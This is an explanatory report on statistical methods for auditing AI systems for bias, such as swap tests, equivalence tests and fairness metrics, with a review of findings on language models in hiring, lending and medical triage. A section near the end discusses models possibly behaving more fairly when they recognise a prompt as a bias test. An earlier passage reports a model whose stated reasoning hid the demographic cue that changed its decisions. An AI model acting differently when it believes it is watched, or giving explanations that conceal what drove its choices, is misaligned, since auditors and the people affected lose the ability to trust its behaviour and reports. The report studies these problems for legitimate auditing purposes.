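Subtracting 1 in the formula is a continuity correction, which many textbooks recommend. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test across 9,595 scenarios and advised against the correction. With it, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of only 1.9% on average, and so missed more real effects. They prefer the mid-p version, whose false alarm rate did not exceed 5% in any scenario. It gives a p-value of about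 0.010 here, so the conclusion is the same.

Now suppose the floor, measured under both names, is 5%, and the flip rate exceeds it by one point, or 0.01. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the root-mean-square shift in an application's chance of passing is about ten points, while the average shift is only two points against women. If most applications shift by about ten points, roughly 60% must shift against women and 40% in their favour. A 50-point penalty on 4% of the applications, with no effect on the rest, would give the same two figures. The auditor can tell these cases apart only by running the same applications many times under each name.

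That excess of one point may be due to chance, since with a floor of 5%, 1,000 pairs could easily produce anywhere from 40 to 60 discordant pairs. The comparison with the floor is therefore inconclusive, although the test of direction shows a gap.

Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated the same contrast. When a description raised the probability of a decision by ten percentage points in every case, McNemar's test detected it 94% of the time with 300 cases, 44% with 100, and less than 1% with 16. When the description raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test rejected the null hypothesis of no difference only 5% of the time, even with 300 cases. A system can therefore pass the test while treating many individuals differently because of their group.

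### When the same CV appears many times

The calculation above assumes that the 1,000 pairs came from 1,000 different CVs. The auditor might instead have run 50 CVs 20 times each under each name. If the model treats one CV less favourably under the woman's name, it will probably do so repeatedly, and the test will count one quirk as up to 20 pieces of evidence, a problem statisticians call clustering.

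The usual adjustment is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per CV. The correlation ρ is 0 if results for one CV are no more alike than results for different CVs, and 1 if they are identical. With 20 runs and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 208 independent ones. Dividing McNemar's statistic by 4.8 gives roughly 1.3, which is far from significant. Correlations can be much higher. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing that ran each task 13 times, reported design effects from 2.4 to 12.4, and at 12.4 the 13 runs carry barely more information than one run.

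A safer method treats each CV, with all its runs, as one unit. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this by resampling whole clusters. For the screener, it would repeatedly draw 50 CVs at random from the 50, allowing repeats and keeping each CV's runs together, and recalculate the gap each time. The spread of those results shows how uncertain the gap is. Ignoring the clusters makes the result look more certain than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, and ignoring clusters is probably one reason.

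Rerunning the same cases cannot make up for having too few of them. Young and Matthews wrote six cases of their own. If a patient's race has no effect, the average difference in each case is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁶, or 64, equally likely patterns. The strongest possible result is for all six differences to have the same sign, which happens in two of the 64 patterns, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/64, or about 0.031. They therefore relied mainly on 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier study.

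Even a correct analysis of 50 CVs may reveal little about other CVs. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a system's performance on a fixed set of test items from its performance on the wider population of similar items. Estimating the first requires only enough runs to average out the model's randomness, while estimating the second also requires enough CVs that resemble the ones the employer receives.

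### Many comparisons

Auditors usually make many comparisons. Testing two sexes and four races across several kinds of job produces dozens. If there is no bias, about one in 20 comparisons will still look significant at the 5% level. Across 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such false positive is 64%.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the screener's p-value of 0.014 were the smallest of eight, the auditor would compare it with 0.00625 and could not report a finding. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits an audit meant to identify areas for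 further investigation. Young and Matthews used both methods. Of their 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the whole study.

The result depends on which comparisons the auditor includes when correcting for multiple tests. Morla and colleagues had planned to correct across every test they ran, then realised that some tests reused the same data and changed the rule after data collection. They disclosed that four results survived under the new rule and six would have survived under the old one. A vendor who wanted a clean result or a campaigner who wanted a damning one could choose the rule that suited them, which is a good reason to fix the list of comparisons before the test begins.

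### The smallest gap a test can find

If a test finds no gap, the reader needs to know how small a gap it could have detected. The standard measure is the smallest gap that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. For matched pairs, the standard error of the signed gap is roughly the square root of the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. In the screener test this is √60 / 1,000, or 0.77 points, so the smallest detectable gap is about 2.2 points. The auditor found a gap of two points, and the test would detect a true gap of that size slightly less than 80% of the time.

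With 100 pairs and the same flip rate, the smallest detectable gap would be nearly seven points, so a vendor could report "no significant difference" for a screener that puts women at a five-point disadvantage. Young and Matthews had a similar problem in their first study. They found no significant differences in opioid recommendations but acknowledged that they could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

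Auditors should estimate in advance how many cases they need, and they can use the floor to do this because McNemar's test uses only discordant pairs. The number of cases needed to expect 25 discordant pairs when there is no effect is 25 divided by the floor. At the floors Bellibatlu and colleagues measured, that is 140 cases for controlled-substance caution and 1,125 for intensive care. The 25 is only illustrative, and a full calculation would start from the smallest gap worth detecting.

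### Showing that a gap is small

A vendor who wants to claim there is no meaningful difference needs an equivalence test. An ordinary test assumes there is no gap and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. An equivalence test instead assumes the gap is at least as large as some margin, and the system passes only if the data contradict this. The standard procedure runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction of the gap. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) shows that passing both at the 5% level is the same as having the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap inside the margin.

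The interval for the screener's two-point gap runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 points. The screener therefore passes with a margin of five points but fails with a margin of three. Its gap is almost certainly real and also smaller than five points. If the auditor had tested only 100 pairs, with six discordant and split four to two, the interval would run from roughly −2 to 6 points. The auditor would find neither a significant gap nor equivalence within five points, and should conclude that the test was too small.

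*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues that compliance audits should use equivalence tests because these put the burden of proof on the firm. Under an ordinary test, a small sample benefits the firm because a real disparity is less likely to show up, while an enormous sample makes even a trivial gap statistically significant. Putting the burden on the firm seems right when a vendor is seeking approval, but a regulator accusing a vendor of discrimination should have to prove it. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) accordingly uses one test to certify that a disparity exceeds a set tolerance and another for screening, where the aim is to avoid missing such a disparity. With a tolerance of three points, the interval for the screener neither establishes a violation nor rules one out.

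The result then depends on the margin, which can't be derived from statistics alone. A vendor allowed to choose a margin of 20 points can pass almost anything. The auditor should set the margin before seeing the results and base it on something outside the test. Young and Matthews allowed one point on a ten-point pain scale, half the change that patients with chronic pain consider important. They acknowledged that this was generous for detecting bias and also reported how the results changed with narrower margins. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, set their margins to the size of the disparities reported in an earlier study, so passing would require ruling out effects that large.

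A model can also pass an equivalence test because it gives nearly every patient the same answer. In 9 of the 17 set-ups that Young and Matthews tested on the clinician-written cases, the model offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time. The rates for other groups could hardly be higher, so equal rates are as uninformative here as they would be for CVs far from the cut-off.

### Planting a known disparity

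The most direct way to check that a test can find bias is to add a known amount and try to measure it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 in a set of triage rankings, and their analysis recovered 0.03, 0.08, 0.19 and 0.48. The estimates tracked the planted sizes, but the margins of error for the two smallest included zero. The check therefore showed that the method worked for effects larger than the disputed ranking disparity, which was 0.067. For hiring, they had to collect 3,000 more rankings, each of four candidates, before they could exclude a penalty of that size.

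Changing the recorded results tests the statistics, but not whether the names affected the model's output. A more demanding check is to build a bias into the model. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) trained a model to detect toxic comments and deliberately corrupted some of the training labels on comments associated with Black people, which produced a known gap in accuracy for testing its auditing method. An auditor who can't retrain the vendor's model could sometimes add an instruction to mark women down slightly, then check whether the swap test detects the penalty when only the names differ.

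The reverse check tests for a disparity that can't exist. Vohra and Ravikiran also compared made-up groups whose names all signalled the same race and sex. If an audit finds bias between two such groups more often than its error rate allows, something is wrong with the cases or the analysis.

### What the report should state

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend rerunning both versions of each case in random order and recording the times, because a company can update a hosted model without changing its name. The report should give the flip rate and the floor for each decision separately, along with the model version, temperature and other settings. The auditor should measure the floor again whenever the system may have changed.

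For the screener, the main result could read: "Across 1,000 CVs, each scored once under each name, the screener passed 52% of applications with a man's name and 50% with a woman's (gap 2 points, 90% interval 0.7 to 3.3; McNemar's test with continuity correction, p = 0.014). Decisions changed in 6% of pairs, against 5% when the same CV was rescored unaltered." The auditor should then report how many comparisons they made and how they corrected for them, what gap the test could have detected, what margin they set and when, and whether they recovered a planted disparity. They should also state whether the result covers only these 1,000 CVs or applicants in general and, if the latter, explain how they chose the CVs.

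## What swap tests of language models have found

The first swap tests of large language models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, contradicted one another. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight early audits. The models favoured women and ethnic minorities in two of them and disadvantaged these groups in four, while the direction varied in the other two. Results conflicted even for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One audit found that GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3 chose women more often from a set of candidates, but assigned women lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time. In medicine, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain differently depending on the patient's race and gender, according to a review of earlier work by Young and Matthews.

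### Hiring decisions by older and newer models

One possible explanation is that models have changed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 entry-level job postings from large US companies and wrote four matched pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model saw one candidate at a time, along with the employer, job title and location, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

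GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Gao and colleagues point out that this gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among human recruiters after adjusting for employer and occupation. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Seven of the nine gaps remained significant after correction for the number of models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

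Gao and colleagues suggest that training models to behave acceptably first reversed the bias and then reduced it. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no significant gap. But a single model can't represent all models released in 2023, and Gao and colleagues did not compare any model before and after that training. One of the early audits on Lukk's list found that Anthropic's Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured women and minorities. Model size may also matter, since Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names the most, by 3.01 points, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had no significant racial gap.

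If an employer had used GPT-3.5-turbo to screen 10,000 Black applicants, about 212 fewer would have passed than if the same applications had carried White names. This gap would have been too small to fail the four-fifths rule. If 50% of applications with White names passed, the impact ratio would be about 0.96.

The flip rate can be much higher than the average gap. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), five times its average gap. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated the answers as fixed, so it is unclear how many of those answers would have changed on a rerun with the same name.

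Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found no clear demographic gap. Most of their 40,726 requests concerned job applications, credit applications or emergency patients. In each domain, the researchers put 40 names on 12 fictional profiles. The models rated each profile from one to five, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in sets of four. The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's, for each domain and format. None of these 36 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

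In hiring, the models shortlisted Black-named applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White-named ones (margin of error from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more). That rules out a gap close to GPT-3.5-turbo's for these profiles. But the narrow margin also means that changing the name hardly ever changed the decision, perhaps because few of the 12 CVs were borderline.

### Rating, ranking and list position

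Lukk argues that the early audits disagreed because they asked models for different kinds of answer. To test this, Lukk wrote appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education costs, based on real GoFundMe appeals, and gave them to 14 models. When the models rated appeals one at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also had small advantages. When the models ranked several appeals together, Asian claimants placed 0.067 places lower than White claimants on average. Black claimants did no worse than White claimants, and the penalty for Hispanic claimants could have been due to chance. Only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage to a disadvantage, and both effects were tiny.

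Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it. The models they tested rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half the advantage Lukk had measured, and the difference was not significant after correction. The rankings showed no penalty, but only the hiring test was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found.

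This could be because Vohra and Ravikiran let the models rank candidates equally, whereas earlier ranking audits required a strict order. When ties are forbidden, a model must put one of two equally suitable candidates first, and a slight association with a name might then decide the order. The reversal could still occur in systems that require a strict ranking.

The order of candidates in a prompt also affects the ranking. In Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 places on average. That was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance, so the evidence shows only that list position mattered about as much as any demographic trait. An auditor who always listed the man's application first could mistake this effect for a preference for men. A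 real screener that lists applicants alphabetically would help people whose surnames come early in the alphabet, and those surnames are more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

Forcing a model to choose can also exaggerate a slight preference, as can setting the temperature to zero. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that counting a model's choices tended to show more gender bias than measuring the probability it gave each answer. If recruiters see only the choice, the exaggerated preference is the one that affects applicants.

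### Ten bias tests on the same ten models

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. All the tests concerned gender and occupation, but only some had the model make a decision about a person. The researchers rebuilt the tests from the published designs, so their scores may differ from those the original software would give.

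Two well-known tests were uninformative because the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. Guey and colleagues report that the other eight all detected bias. That count is probably too high, because they averaged the absolute value of each model's score, and that average will be above zero even if the scores are pure noise. One of the eight, an ordinary swap test with yes-or-no decisions, had an average signed score of 0.00, and its direction was close to random when they resampled the questions.

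The results of five tests had a clear direction. In the table below, a positive score favours men or matches a stereotype about men's and women's jobs, and a negative score favours women.

| Test | What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Writes a description of a person | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Rates its agreement with opinions about work | +0.19 |
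| Hiring | Picks one of two equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

The same models that picked women over equally qualified men still wrote stereotyped descriptions of people in different jobs. An employer whose system summarises applications and recommends candidates would therefore need to test both outputs. The bias may also differ for salary estimates. In tests by Keita and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini estimated higher salaries for the male versions of CVs.

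Guey and colleagues found the same contrast for social class. When asked to choose between candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds, the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. The pattern did not hold for age, where the hiring test showed a preference for younger candidates and BiasLab's results leaned the other way. The response format therefore does not reliably predict the direction of bias for every trait.

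The order of the models from most to least biased also varied from test to test. Guey and colleagues measured agreement between the orders with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every test puts the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. W was 0.07, below the 0.12 that random orders would average. It had to exceed 0.23 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed weak agreement, but strong agreement is very unlikely.

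The tests' rankings might differ because leading models are too similar to rank. To check, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. Several tests then ranked the models more consistently across the two halves of their questions, but the rankings still differed from test to test. The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different things. Their evidence is incomplete because they did not run the two most reliable tests on the added models.

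A company choosing between vendors shouldn't rely on a single test's scores. Guey and colleagues estimate that ranking such similar models reliably would take about 38 questions instead of 12 on their hiring test, and about 248 instead of 40 on Marked Personas. The extra questions would make each test's ranking more repeatable but wouldn't make the two rankings agree.

Refusals make the comparison even harder. Claude Sonnet 4 always refused to choose between a man and a woman based only on their names, and both it and GPT-5.2 declined to choose by age. Guey and colleagues say refusal is arguably the right response and recommend reporting it as a separate outcome. Scoring it as unbiased would reward a model for not answering. An auditor should also check whether refusals are more common for one group. Young and Matthews did this for the 70 invalid answers among their 58,080 responses and found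 no sign that they depended on the patient's race or sex.

### Company details and job advertisements

Many audits use short, artificial prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether more realistic prompts would change the results. They asked models to screen real CVs under different names, always with an instruction to avoid bias. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was below two percentage points for all four open models they tested. When they added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps appeared in every model. For Mistral Small, one of the open models, adding Meta's details increased the gap from about 2 to 11 points.

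The largest gaps were about 12 percentage points, averaged over four versions of the anti-bias instruction. They consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. If half of the favoured group got an interview, a gap of that size would give the other group an impact ratio of 0.76, below four-fifths.

The effect depended on combinations of prompt details that would be hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of six to nine points when the prompt included Meta's details and asked for only a yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning first, then returned when it also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used an older version of Claude for this last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

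Gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity statements taken from Meta's careers page, which suggests those statements did not cause the gaps. Wording mattered more in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which varied the language of job advertisements. Inclusive wording led some models to favour non-White candidates, while wording about cultural fit led some to penalise them. The two studies used different models and changed different parts of the prompt, so neither result refutes the other. An employer could reasonably test its screener with its own advertisements instead of a generic prompt.

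Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or sex. Neither trait appeared in its reasoning, which contained only plausible comments about skills and experience.

Karvonen and Marks also signalled race on CVs without names, by adding membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. When the prompt included details about Meta, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so the researchers checked whether race explained the preference. Using a separate set of prompts, they found a pattern of activity inside the open models that differed for Black and White people. Setting that pattern to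 a neutral midpoint while the models read the CVs removed most of the college effect, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and used it.

The same edit reduced the gaps in their other realistic tests to below 2.5 points, but outside auditors can use this method only if they have access to the model's internals. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so they did not test whether newer models behave differently when an employer adds this kind of detail.

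### When models can identify the test

Several researchers have suggested that models behave better when a prompt looks like a bias test. A prompt is easy to recognize as a test if it contains four identical applications under names that suggest four different races. Gao and Kreiss found that drawing attention to the testing context or to gender changed the results of gender-bias tests, even though the underlying question was the same.

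Lukk compared an obvious swap test with a disguised one by asking models to divide $10,000 among claimants. In the obvious version, the appeals were identical except for the names, and most models gave everyone the same amount nearly every time. In the disguised version, each claimant had a different story, and Lukk rotated the names so that, over many prompts, each group appeared equally often with each story. The typical model then split the money equally in only 2% of prompts about race, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups grew from $36 to $121.

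Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, and when the amounts vary between stories, even an unbiased model will usually show some gap by chance. The result is still a good reason to include disguised cases in an audit, because asking a model to divide money between identical appeals doesn't test how it handles a difficult choice.

Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may have detected the test, they may have learned to respond carefully to prompts that resemble bias tests, or they may have treated equal claims equally. Lukk thinks the behaviour is specific to race and gender, because the models rarely divided the money equally when otherwise identical claimants differed in why they needed help. But many people would consider it relevant whether a claimant lost a job in a layoff or through drinking.

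For a better comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran gave models sets of four applications that were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied all four candidates every time, just as they did when only the implied race differed. Ties between otherwise identical candidates are therefore no evidence that a model is hiding a racial preference.

Vohra and Ravikiran then showed the models the earlier requests and asked what each had been for. Answering in their own words, the models described 89% of the obvious race comparisons as bias tests, but also 89% of the hobby comparisons and only 2% of the disguised race comparisons. When given a list of possible purposes instead, they chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised race comparisons and 74% of similar sets with no demographic difference, so the list evidently suggested the answer. A model's answer afterwards also doesn't show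 what influenced its original decision, so these figures can't settle whether recognising a test changes behaviour.

Disguising a test can bias its results, because the auditor no longer compares identical applications. In a side test of different instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule accidentally assigned Black names to weaker applications. Black-named candidates appeared to lose 0.32 points under one version of the instructions, but the effect disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications under both sets of names.

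### Patient labels and pain treatment

Audits in medicine have also reached very different conclusions. A team led by Mahmud Omar at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient, using 31 social and demographic labels and a version with no label, according to TechTarget. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes, and no further testing more often for patients described as having low incomes.

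*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. The differences persisted after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines supported them. A needless psychiatric assessment can delay the right treatment, so recommending more care doesn't necessarily benefit the patient.

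*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 showed no less bias than GPT-4o in 500 emergency cases. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. This is evidence against the idea that each new generation of models will be less biased.

Young and Matthews tested 17 models on pain cases, changing the patient's race and sex. Doctors in the US have tended to give less pain treatment to patients from racial minorities, and a model trained on medical records and other text might have learned to do the same. Young and Matthews did not find that pattern. None of their comparisons survived statistical correction across the whole study. Six survived a narrower correction within a single model, and in all six a Black patient got a higher pain rating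 or more opioid offers than a White man. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on, offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often. All six comparisons stated the patient's race outright, although the researchers had expected bias to be more likely when only a name suggested it.

The finding is strong for pain ratings. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the test could rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The finding is less certain for opioid decisions. In nine of the 238 comparisons of how often models offered an opioid, the test could not rule out a difference of more than ten percentage points, and only a margin of about 16 points would cover every comparison, so a hospital could not use this result to show that its model offers opioids equally.

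The two audits may conflict less than they seem to. Many of the largest differences Omar and colleagues reported involved income or LGBTQIA+ labels, which Young and Matthews did not vary. Young and Matthews also cite an emergency-triage audit in which a psychiatric history or homelessness led models to make harmful changes to patients' priority, but race, language and insurance did not. The two teams also asked different questions, and stereotypes have more room to affect a model's answer about mental-health assessment than its answer about the pain of a broken leg.

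The details in a case can also prevent a test from detecting bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models copied it every time. They removed the score because they could not tell from a copied number whether a model judged patients differently. Tonneau and colleagues found that a name and a stated label can produce gaps in opposite directions, so the choice of cue may explain further differences.

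### What a null result supports

A test that finds no significant gap can support a narrow claim of no bias if it was precise enough to rule out gaps that matter. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring result supports such a claim for the five models, 12 CVs and names they used. Their lending and triage tests could have missed larger biases, because the smallest ranking differences they could detect were 0.13 and 0.23 places, both larger than the penalty Lukk reported. The study also does not show how the models would respond to an applicant's dialect or disability.

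A swap test's result may not apply to the same model with different settings. Young and Matthews found that switching on DeepSeek's reasoning reduced its opioid offers by 9 to 13 points across all patients. Across their models and settings, the share of cases in which a White man received the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%. Those differences are much larger than any racial gap they measured. They show how little one configuration can reveal about another, though they are not evidence of bias. If a vendor changes the prompt or turns on reasoning after an audit, the auditor needs to run the test again.

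A gap that favours a historically disadvantaged group is still unequal treatment, as Gao and colleagues argue. A White applicant whom Llama 3.1 8B rejects because of his name has the same complaint as a Black applicant whom GPT-3.5-turbo rejects because of hers, and Title VII's ban on racial discrimination protects both. The newer bias doesn't make up for the older one either, since the applicants who gain are rarely the people who lost. Auditors should therefore look for gaps in both directions. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap of the 14 models, but it would have passed a test designed only to detect harm to Black applicants.

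## Measuring performance separately for each group

A hospital's model might miss more emergencies among younger patients than among older ones, even if it passes every swap test. A stratified performance test can reveal this by comparing the model's predictions with what later happened to real patients, separately for each group.

### Cases, outcomes and group labels

For each case, the auditor needs the system's output, the outcome it was supposed to predict and the person's group. The cases should resemble those the system handles in practice. A model's performance on patients at a city teaching hospital may be a poor guide to its performance in a rural clinic.

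An audit of completed assessments could find equal results across groups and still miss the applicants who couldn't finish. *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias* (Hall, 2022) gives the example of job applicants who can't see the screen or whose speech the voice recognition software can't understand. The auditor should also count the people in each group who started but dropped out.

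Outcomes are often missing for the people a system turned down. An employer learns how well its recruits perform but not how rejected applicants would have performed, and a lender sees repayments only from people who got loans. The auditor can check how many of the accepted applicants did well, but can't count the good applicants who were rejected. One remedy is to have experts assess a sample of rejected files without seeing the model's score. Another is for the employer to interview a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off.

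A system can also change the outcome it predicts. If an alert brings a nurse who prevents the emergency, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. A hospital can avoid this by recording the model's alerts for a few weeks without showing them to staff.

### Rates from one table of counts

Suppose a hospital has done this with a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate within a day. The auditor has records for 100 older and 100 younger patients:

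| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, deteriorated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Older, stayed stable | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Younger, deteriorated | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Younger, stayed stable | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 50% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones. The other common rates come from the same counts:

| Metric | Meaning | Older | Younger |
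|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Share of patients who deteriorated that had an alert | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | Share of stable patients that had an alert | 10/50 = 0.20 | 4/80 = 0.05 |
| Precision | Share of patients with an alert that deteriorated | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Selection rate | Share of all patients that had an alert | 50/100 = 0.50 | 20/100 = 0.20 |

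The model catches the same share of emergencies in both groups, and its alerts are equally reliable. But a stable older patient is four times as likely as a stable younger one to get a false alarm.

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, regardless of group. Many analysts also require the score to match the true chance, so that 70% of patients with a score of 0.7 deteriorate. The alerts in the table are not calibrated across groups. Among patients without an alert, 10 of 50 older patients deteriorated (20%), compared with 4 of 80 younger ones (5%). A nurse who treated "no alert" as equally reassuring for everyone would underestimate the risk to older patients.

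A calibrated score can still have different precision in different groups once the hospital sets a cut-off. Suppose 50 patients in each group score 0.6 or above and get an alert. If 40 of the older patients score 0.9 and ten score 0.6, about 42 of the 50 will deteriorate. If ten of the younger patients score 0.9 and 40 score 0.6, about 33 will. Precision is then 0.84 for the older group and 0.66 for the younger group, even though each score means the same risk in both.

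### Why the metrics conflict

The unequal false positive rates in the hospital table follow from the other figures. For a group of n people with base rate p, the model correctly flags TPR × p × n of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct alert. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p) × n people who did not have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

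FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to show that some common fairness criteria are incompatible. If precision and the true positive rate are both 0.8 in each group, the last two terms multiply to 0.2. The first term is 1 for older patients and 0.25 for younger ones, so their false positive rates must be 0.20 and 0.05.

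The hospital could equalise the false positive rates, but then either precision or the share of emergencies caught would differ between the groups. If it raised the younger patients' rate to 0.20 and still caught 80% of their emergencies, there would be 16 false alarms for 16 correct alerts, and precision would fall to 0.5. If it lowered the older patients' rate to 0.05 and kept their precision at 0.8, the model would catch only 20% of their emergencies. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or in special cases, such as a model that raises no false alarms.

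Two measures of equal performance conflicted in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova checked the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were right. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, high-risk ratings that were equally accurate for both groups guaranteed some difference in error rates.

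Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, at scores above 4 on a ten-point scale, and suggested 7 instead. Chouldechova found a large imbalance at that cut-off too. A higher cut-off also misses more people who go on to reoffend, and she cites estimates that each miss costs at least 2.6 times as much as a false alarm.

### Choosing and justifying a metric

A system usually can't satisfy every criterion, so the auditor has to decide which errors matter most, based on what happens to the people affected. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) illustrates this with two false positives in face recognition. A casino that mistakes a visitor for a big spender may offer free hospitality, which doesn't harm the visitor, while a shop that mistakes a customer for a known thief may throw the customer out.

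In the hospital example, a missed emergency could kill a patient, while a false alarm only sends a nurse on an unnecessary visit, so the true positive rate should come first. In sentencing, the false positive rate matters much more. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which high-risk defendants get the longest permitted sentence and others get the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the longest and shortest sentences. If that gap were a year and the false positive rates were 0.20 and 0.05, people in the first group who would not reoffend would serve about eight weeks longer on average than their counterparts in the second.

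A gap in false positive rates may reflect different base rates rather than a fault in the model, so it doesn't prove that the model was badly built. But the extra weeks still harm the people who serve them. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* notes that patient populations and the consequences of errors differ between settings, so no single metric suits all of health care.

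Hall recommends starting with simple measures that have agreed thresholds, because clients may not understand elaborate ones. For a yes-or-no result, the measure could be the impact ratio, with the four-fifths rule as its threshold. For a numerical score, it could be the standardised mean difference, which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the scores' standard deviation. These are sensible first checks, but they don't show whether the outputs were correct.

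As with the margin in an equivalence test, the auditor should choose the metric before seeing any results and explain the choice. The report should include the full table of counts so that a reader who disagrees with the choice can calculate the other rates.

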